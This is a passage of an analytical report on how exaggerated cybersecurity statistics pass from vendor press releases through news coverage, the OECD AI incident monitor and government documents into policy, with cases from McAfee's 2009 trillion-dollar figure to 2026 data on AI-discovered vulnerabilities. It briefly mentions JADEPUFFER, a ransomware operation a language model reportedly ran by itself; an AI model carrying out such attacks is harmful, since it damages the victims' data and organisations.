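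The health studies therefore can't show how often vendors exaggerate. They do make it likely that trade reporters repeat exaggeration when it occurs, because the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news held for universities and journals in two countries. But security reporters may be more sceptical of companies than health reporters are of universities.

Drug companies are a closer parallel, since they also sell the remedy. In *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research*, a third of the releases gave no figures for the study's results, and few noted any limitations. Those that gave figures used ratios, which can make an effect look bigger than it is. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* warns that journalists may adopt this way of presenting a drug's benefits. KnowBe4 did something similar when it reported a 53.5% rise in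 phishing emails that used AI. By its own figures, their share of all phishing emails rose by about 29 percentage points.

Vendors also have less reason than universities to be careful. A university press officer can be reassured by evidence that caution doesn't reduce news coverage. But a vendor's report is also sales material, and a frightening percentage can help sell an email filter even if no newspaper prints it. The Cardiff trial measured news coverage, so its results don't show whether caution would reduce a vendor's sales.

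Reporters may repeat some caveats more often in security news. In the combined British data from universities and journals, 46% of stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one. ESET's caveat about PromptLock appeared in 12 of 13 early stories. This is only one case, and whether criminals are using a piece of malware matters more to the story than the limits of an observational study do.

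### Which measures the evidence supports

Of the ways to prevent exaggeration, stating the sample has the best support. *Influence of medical journal press releases* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2012) examined 343 newspaper stories about papers in five medical journals. The researchers checked whether each story gave an absolute risk, such as the number of patients in a hundred who had a heart attack, which readers need to judge the size of an effect. When the press release gave one, 53% of the stories did too, compared with 9% when it didn't. The evidence is correlational, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for the content of the paper's abstract and for differences between journals.

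The equivalent in a vendor report would be "35% of the 200 organisations we analysed", if 200 were the number. If Veriti had written that, about half the stories might have kept it, and readers of the rest could have found it with one click. Later writers would also have found it harder to turn the figure into a share of all organisations. But stating the sample doesn't make a count correct, and the MIT paper stated its sample too.

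The trial by Adams and colleagues is the only randomised evidence for careful headlines, and the effect it found was small. Still, a caveat in a headline adds only one or two words, and it is the caveat most likely to reach people who see only an aggregator's list. "Prototype AI ransomware" would have been as accurate as anything ESET wrote. The company should repeat the caveat in the opening sentences, partly because at newspapers someone other than the reporter often writes the headline.

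There is less evidence on disclosing commercial interests. Schwartz and colleagues found that stories were less likely to name a study's funder when the press release left it out than when there was no press release, perhaps because reporters who have a release feel less need to read the paper. This suggests that companies should state their interest in the release, ideally beside the figure. The figure is harder to quote without the interest when both are in one sentence, such as "KnowBe4, which sells an email filter, found AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed", than when the disclosure is at the bottom of the page. None of these studies tested whether disclosure makes readers trust the figure less.

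A link to the CVE record mainly helps people who open it, and the health studies suggest that many reporters won't. Schwartz and colleagues found that, among stories that gave figures, 26% used a number that was only in the press release, while 7% used one that was only in the paper's abstract. A vendor should therefore name the affected product and its developer in the release as well as linking to the record. The record can also be wrong, as the "ChatGPT" and SQLite cases showed.

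Links are more valuable later, because they lead to the corrected record. They would work better if databases and news sites displayed a record's current status beside its number, so readers could see if MITRE had rejected it. Gracia tested something like this on five language models, using passages of EU law that officials had later corrected. The models chose the right version 53% of the time when they saw the old and new ones without labels, barely better than chance. With a date and a label marking the correction, the four larger models were right in 99–100% of cases.

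The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and the models tested are well behind today's best. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools, and had an AI model do most of the study's readings. But the result suggests that a clear status label could help programs as well as people.

Companies could also agree on rules, so that none loses out by being more careful than its rivals. From 2014, many British universities signed a public commitment to mention animals when they publicised animal research. The share of their press releases that presented such research as if it applied to people fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014–15. Bratton and colleagues think the commitment probably caused the drop, although they have no comparison group of universities that didn't sign. A similar rule for security companies could require a sample size and a definition with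 every percentage. Editors could check for both without knowing anything about security.

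## What reaches policymakers

Politicians quoted security companies' numbers long before those numbers were about AI. In May 2009, US President Barack Obama said in a speech that cybercriminals had stolen intellectual property worth "up to $1 trillion" from businesses in a single year. The figure came from a press release by McAfee, which sells antivirus software. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), writing for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, traced it to a calculation by McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff.

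This precedent is unusually easy to trace because the White House published a footnote. The AI figures from 2025 and 2026 can mostly be traced only as far as the agencies and databases that inform policymakers, so how officials used them is largely a matter of inference.

### The trillion-dollar press release

In 2008 McAfee commissioned a survey of about 1,000 executives, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped write the report. The companies reported losing an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property that year. The report gave no worldwide total. Sal Viveros, the McAfee public relations official in charge, told ProPublica that people kept asking for one, "so we worked on a model". The model multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries McAfee had studied.

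The surveyed companies had reported combined losses of $4.6 billion, so McAfee must have multiplied them by about 217 to reach $1 trillion. An executive who overstated a loss by $50 million would have added nearly $11 billion to the total.

Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the press release a few days before publication and says she raised concerns about the number. Viveros says Purdue never told McAfee that the data couldn't support it. Eugene Spafford, who ran the Purdue centre, was "kind of appalled" when the figure appeared in the news. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor whom the report listed as a contributor, hadn't known about the figure in advance and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

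Four months later, the figure appeared on the second page of the White House's review of cybersecurity policy, with a footnote to the press release. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, told ProPublica she had been comfortable with the figure because Purdue researchers seemed to be behind it, but they hadn't produced it and didn't believe it. She became wary after asking how McAfee had arrived at it. MIT's name later reassured reporters writing about ransomware in the same way.

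The claim changed as people repeated it. Obama changed McAfee's "more than $1 trillion" to "up to" $1 trillion. By July 2012 General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, was giving $1 trillion as the global cost of all cybercrime, not just of stolen intellectual property. Later, International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* covered a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that found flaws in the 2009 estimate, but the article opened by wrongly crediting the estimate to the same think tank.

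Alexander also told audiences that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited the security company Symantec. Maass and Rajagopalan tried to find the source:

- Symantec had cited a legal paper that didn't contain the number. One of its researchers said the footnote should have led to a paper that cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI.
- The FBI said it hadn't developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative.
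- The Trade Representative's office said the figure came from industry and pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce.
- The Chamber of Commerce credited the FBI.

Alexander was urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the main sponsors of a bill, quoted the $250 billion figure in the Senate, and Collins presented it as Alexander's belief. The bill failed there days later, according to SecurityWeek's *When Public Relations Departments Do Cybercrime Research*. Leaders used these numbers to argue for a law, but the record does not show that the numbers changed anyone's vote.

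### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why survey estimates of losses are so fragile. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 people to estimate the losses of a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so a single person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds

$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

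to the national total. Five such people would produce a $50 billion crime wave. These errors don't cancel out, because a victim who forgets a loss can only reduce it to zero, while there is no limit to how much another can exaggerate.

The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people will reach about 20 of them. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses are spread as unevenly as American wealth, roughly half the estimate will come from one person. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion.

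One respondent in 1,000 can't move a percentage by more than a tenth of a point, so the percentages in Proofpoint's survey of ransomware victims don't have the $10 billion problem. But they may have another problem that Florêncio and Herley describe, which is that people will answer questions about things they couldn't observe. Some surveys asked victims how much the thief had obtained, which victims often don't know. In the 2006 survey, the median answer was $500, although the median victim had lost nothing. An attacker's use of AI may be another thing that victims report without having been able to observe it.

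Florêncio and Herley advise ignoring any survey that doesn't disclose its method. An official could apply that rule without statistical training, and it would have kept McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate out of the White House review, because McAfee hadn't published how it calculated the figure.

### Which threats get reported

Officials would get a skewed picture even if every vendor counted carefully, because vendors choose which attacks to write about. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Security companies wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit groups. In 22 reports, civil society was the main subject.

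Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the reports' commercial purpose. A free public report advertises a company's paid services, so it helps if the attack used a new technique, the victim was prominent and the attacker was famous. Campaign groups rarely have the money to become customers, and attackers can often break into their systems with cheap, familiar methods. Commercial spyware, which governments buy to hack the phones of critics and suspects, appeared in only 8 of the 629 company reports. By 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had detected the infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

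Nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society, so the 13% can't by itself show neglect. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, which specialises in studying attacks on civil society, and the paper acknowledges that independent centres have their own bias. Reports about a single attacker provide better evidence. Of 57 company reports on APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Yet Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, and the security company SecureWorks put the share at 36% in another. A reader of the company reports would have thought that APT28 only occasionally targeted civil society.

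Journalists then choose among the vendors' reports. Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets call this a "double bias" in *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*. They found that hacking operations received significantly more news coverage when the attackers had used a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Operations against military or financial targets received less coverage.

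Their article opens by contrasting The Mask, a sophisticated espionage group that made few headlines in 2014, with the attack that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, which produced more than 2,000 stories. In the full data, however, the difference in coverage between disruptive attacks and espionage wasn't statistically significant. They also found no significant link between coverage and whether the attackers came from Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The characteristics they tested explain only a limited part of why some operations get more coverage than others.

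European media have a related bias. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023), from a research project that keeps a database of cyber incidents, found that the media over-reported attacks that knock websites offline or deface them. They under-reported data theft relative to its share of incidents, although it often does more damage. EuRepoC warns that this can distort the public's sense of the threat and lead governments to spend security budgets badly, but it didn't measure either effect.

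None of this research is about AI, but the preference for novelty probably applies. In 2025 an attack that used a language model was new enough to merit a report and a headline, unlike one that used a stolen password. An official who estimated AI's share of attacks from vendor reports would therefore have overestimated it, even if every report was accurate. Once most criminals use AI, though, vendors will have little reason to mention it, and their reports could make it look rarer than it is.

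### A database of incidents made from news

Some of this coverage reaches governments through the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD says the database is meant to provide evidence for AI policy. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and an AI hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

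The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news story becomes an entry:

1. A commercial service called Event Registry groups news articles that seem to be about the same event and passes on the groups that mention AI.
2. A small language model discards irrelevant events, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards.
3. The models then label each article separately. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
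4. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system picks by the rank of the outlet in its country.
5. For four days the system adds new articles about the event. Later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the information. Every entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and the summaries are labelled as AI-generated.

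The entry for PromptLock, New York University's prototype ransomware, shows how the voting works. The OECD's system correctly labelled the event a hazard, based on five articles published after ESET's update of 3 September 2025 had made the academic origin public. The model labelled three of the articles as hazards and two as incidents with real harm. One of the two was a South African broadcaster's story about the "first ever" AI-powered ransomware. The model's stated reason for that label was that PromptLock harms people by locking their data, although it had never locked a victim's data. The other was a general article on ransomware, which may have described real attacks by someone else. If the model had also labelled one of the other three articles as an incident, the database would have recorded the prototype as having caused real harm.

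Majority voting works well if voters make their mistakes independently, but news outlets copy one another. Three reprints of one mistaken agency story would outvote stories by two reporters who had called the researchers. The four-day limit is also too short to catch some corrections. SecurityWeek fixed its story about the "ChatGPT vulnerability" within days, but MIT took more than six months to withdraw its ransomware paper. The monitor writes each summary when it creates the entry, so even a correction that arrives in time may not change the summary.

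The system can also turn a general statistic into an incident. In January 2026 the security company Check Point (2026) announced that organisations had experienced an average of 1,968 attacks a week in 2025, up 70% since 2023, "as attackers increasingly leverage automation and AI". By using "as", Check Point connected the two trends without saying how much one contributed to the other. Lagonsin (2026) named AI as the cause in the headline, *AI drives 70% surge in weekly cyber attacks in 2025*, though the article more carefully reported that Check Point "links" the rise to automation and AI.

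The monitor's summary may have come from that story or a similar one. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) describes the attacks as "driven by attackers leveraging AI and automation". It also omits the word "average", so the figure of 1,968 attacks per organisation looks like a worldwide total. The model classified this as an incident, with the explanation that AI systems "have directly led to these harms". The summary includes no specific attack, victim or AI system.

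An August entry, the OECD's *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026), reports that ransomware incidents had doubled in a year and, separately, that employees' use of chatbots had raised the risk of exposing company data. The summary doesn't indicate that the chatbots caused the ransomware, but the model classified AI as "directly linked" to the harm and logged an incident.

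The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) gives the same label to JADEPUFFER, the ransomware operation that a language model reportedly ran by itself. The label is correct if Sysdig's account is accurate. But anyone who counts the monitor's entries to see whether AI attacks are increasing will give JADEPUFFER the same weight as Check Point's press release.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. The data measure media coverage, as the title makes clear, but a civil servant preparing a briefing could easily leave out "reported by the media" and present the figures as trends in the incidents and hazards themselves.

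### References to research that doesn't exist

In the article that CISAC publicised, Rachel George, a lecturer in international relations at Stanford, describes two other public bodies that, like ENISA, published faulty references. South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were invented. In the United States, a government assessment of children's health cited studies that didn't exist and misattributed others. The Washington Post found that dozens of the report's footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations.

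George opens by claiming that all three bodies published documents "built partly on research that did not exist". That is fair for South Africa and the American report, but it overstates the problem at ENISA, many of whose sources may have been real. In the next paragraph, George more carefully calls ENISA's references "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous".

In a 2025 test that George cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented about one in five of its citations, and did worse on obscure topics than on well-known ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones that search for sources before answering should invent fewer. The pattern still matters for specialised policy work, where few readers know the literature well enough to notice an invented paper.

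George recommends that governments audit references before publication, much as they audit budgets, and points out that software can do much of the work. This would have caught South Africa's six invented citations but not McAfee's trillion-dollar figure, because the White House's footnote accurately cited a real press release with the number in its headline. To check a statistic like that, someone has to read the source and ask how McAfee arrived at the number.

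### From a document to a decision

| Claim | Where it reached officials | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee's $1 trillion | White House review and Obama's speech, 2009 | Officials kept quoting it for three years |
| $250 billion in stolen intellectual property | Alexander's speech and the Senate, 2012 | The bill it supported failed |
| AI-supported phishing as 80% of social engineering | ENISA's summary, 2025 | The next edition's summary gave no such figure |
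| A 70% rise in attacks "driven" by AI | OECD monitor, 2026 | No decision traced to it |
| Anthropic's espionage report | A committee of the US House of Representatives, 2025 | The committee held a hearing |

Only Anthropic's report is clearly linked to an official action, which was to ask questions. For the rest, a number in an executive summary plausibly affects what officials worry about, since that is why agencies write these summaries. But officials who set budgets also hear from lobbyists, their own intelligence services and companies that have been attacked, and they seldom record which statistic persuaded them.

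ProPublica asked the National Security Agency whether it knew of the criticism of Alexander's figures or had other data to support them. The agency replied that the information was public and "appropriately sourced". Lieberman's office answered that McAfee, Symantec and Alexander were "reputable sources". Neither office addressed whether the figures were right, and both seem to have judged them by who had said them. When claims are judged this way, they gain authority each time a more senior person repeats them.

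### What the evidence showed in 2026

Some of the best recent data are about flaws that AI has found. Anthropic and others had warned that AI would uncover vulnerabilities faster than anyone could fix them, and some commentators expected a "vulnpocalypse" of mass attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked whether this was happening. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

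Poireault (2026) reported this under the headline *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, which makes the rate sound surprisingly low, although it was about the same as for all vulnerabilities in the period. A reader who doesn't know the usual rate would take "just 1%" as a sign that AI-discovered flaws are safer than others. CyberScoop (2026) more accurately reported that they were no more or less likely to be exploited. Even that is slightly too firm, because 14 is a small number and, by a standard calculation, is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 0.8% and 2.2%.

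According to The Next Web, Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". That conclusion could change with new evidence.

Most of the flaws AI has found are still secret. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software, but only 126 had become CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those. Garrity also tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings for which the software's makers had 90 days before the details could come out. By 21 July 2026 they had released patches for 27. Attackers can't easily use a flaw they don't know about, so the rate of exploitation could rise as details emerge, or if criminals find the same flaws with their own models.

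The 1.3% figure also leaves out most of what people mean by AI-enabled attacks. It counts only flaws that someone publicly credited to AI, so it misses those that criminals find with a chatbot and don't disclose. It also excludes attacks that use AI to exploit known flaws. For example, it doesn't count JADEPUFFER, the most striking AI-run attack of the year, because the attack got in through a Langflow flaw catalogued in 2025.

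VulnCheck found mixed signs on whether attackers are getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month held steady at roughly 200. The median may have fallen because researchers are publishing more flaws, which would make a larger share of the exploited ones recent even if attackers work at the same speed.

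VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it has a commercial interest in showing that most flaws are not urgent, but its definitions and counts are public.

ENISA's September 2026 threat report was restrained about AI. Attempts to knock websites offline made up 51.3% of recorded activity, and state espionage made up 5.9%. Ideology motivated 57.3% of the activity. These shares partly reflect what is visible in public sources, since activists publicize their attacks and spies hide theirs. In November, the agency sounded more alarmed. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) covers a newer ENISA report, which also describes how AI helps defenders.

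The evidence from individual cases is stronger than it was in 2025. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks* (2026), IBM researchers found that a criminal group had used malware written with a language model in ransomware attacks early that year. The malware kept the intruders' access open and helped them steal data. A competent programmer could have written it by hand, so the case is stronger evidence that criminals use AI than that AI made these attacks worse. JADEPUFFER and the attack on a British school are better evidence of AI doing work during an attack.

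Officials also have some confirmation of what models can do, as distinct from what criminals have done with them. Britain's cybersecurity agency described the weaknesses that AI companies found in current cryptography as valid. The 2026 evidence supports the conclusion that the threat is serious and growing. It doesn't show what percentage of attacks AI is behind, and it doesn't support the claim that AI was already behind most attacks in 2024.

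### The case that inflated claims do damage

Security budgets are limited, so spending on one threat leaves less for others. An official who believes that AI drives 80% of ransomware will see AI detectors as urgent. ENISA's 2026 report links 60.4% of unauthorised access to exploited vulnerabilities, and the main remedy for those is to install updates, whether or not the intruder used AI. Threats that vendors leave out get even less money. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that activists and journalists go undefended partly because neither policymakers nor funders know how often attackers target them.

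False alarms may also discredit true ones, as some experts' reactions suggest. Kevin Beaumont was right about the MIT paper's sources, but he also declared that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Sysdig reported JADEPUFFER about eight months later. SQLite's creator responded to the invented flaws by advising people to assume that new ones were probably fake, although some were real. If even experts overcorrect, a minister who feels misled by one number may well dismiss the next.

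Inflated figures also make real changes harder to see. By the MIT paper's method, AI's share of ransomware attacks was already falling slightly in 2024, before the first detailed cases appeared. A government that accepted that method could not have noticed criminals starting to use AI, or told whether its measures were working.

EuRepoC and the experts whom ProPublica interviewed say that bad estimates can distort spending. This is plausible, but the weak point in the argument is that neither identifies a programme that got money because of a bad estimate. The best-known figures of 2012 were quoted in support of a bill that didn't pass.

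### The case that the warnings were early

People who defend the warnings can point out that they soon came true. ESET predicted in August 2025 that criminals would adopt PromptLock's technique, and within a year JADEPUFFER had reportedly gone further. An official who believed the vendors in 2025 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who waited for proof.

Waiting for confirmation also has a drawback that sceptics tend to leave out. EuRepoC found that the media report a cyber incident on average six months after it starts, and careful studies take longer. Laws take longer still. Obama gave his speech in 2009, and Congress was still arguing over a bill in 2012. A government that acts only on confirmed cases will be legislating for a threat that is years out of date, which is a serious problem when AI models improve every few months.

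The exaggeration did not necessarily lead to bad advice. Hospitals that improved their patching because of a garbled story about ChatGPT were still better off. Maass and Rajagopalan criticized the trillion-dollar figure but accepted that there was a great deal of cybercrime and that its cost could be higher than the worst estimates.

This is a good defence of warnings that were predictions, such as ESET's, which looks sound, but not of a false measurement. Siegel and colleagues claimed to have counted attacks that had already happened. An AI-run attack in July 2026 can't make it true that AI drove 80% of them in 2024, just as the growth of cybercrime since 2009 hasn't made McAfee's multiplication correct.

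The distinction hardly matters for many decisions. An official deciding whether to make agencies install updates faster only needs to know that attackers are getting better, and the vendors were right about that. But it matters a great deal when officials divide a budget between AI-related threats and everything else, or decide how tightly to restrict a model, because those choices depend on the size of the problem. VulnCheck's 1.3% is more useful for those choices than any of the 80% figures. If the same count reaches 5% next year, officials will know that something has changed.
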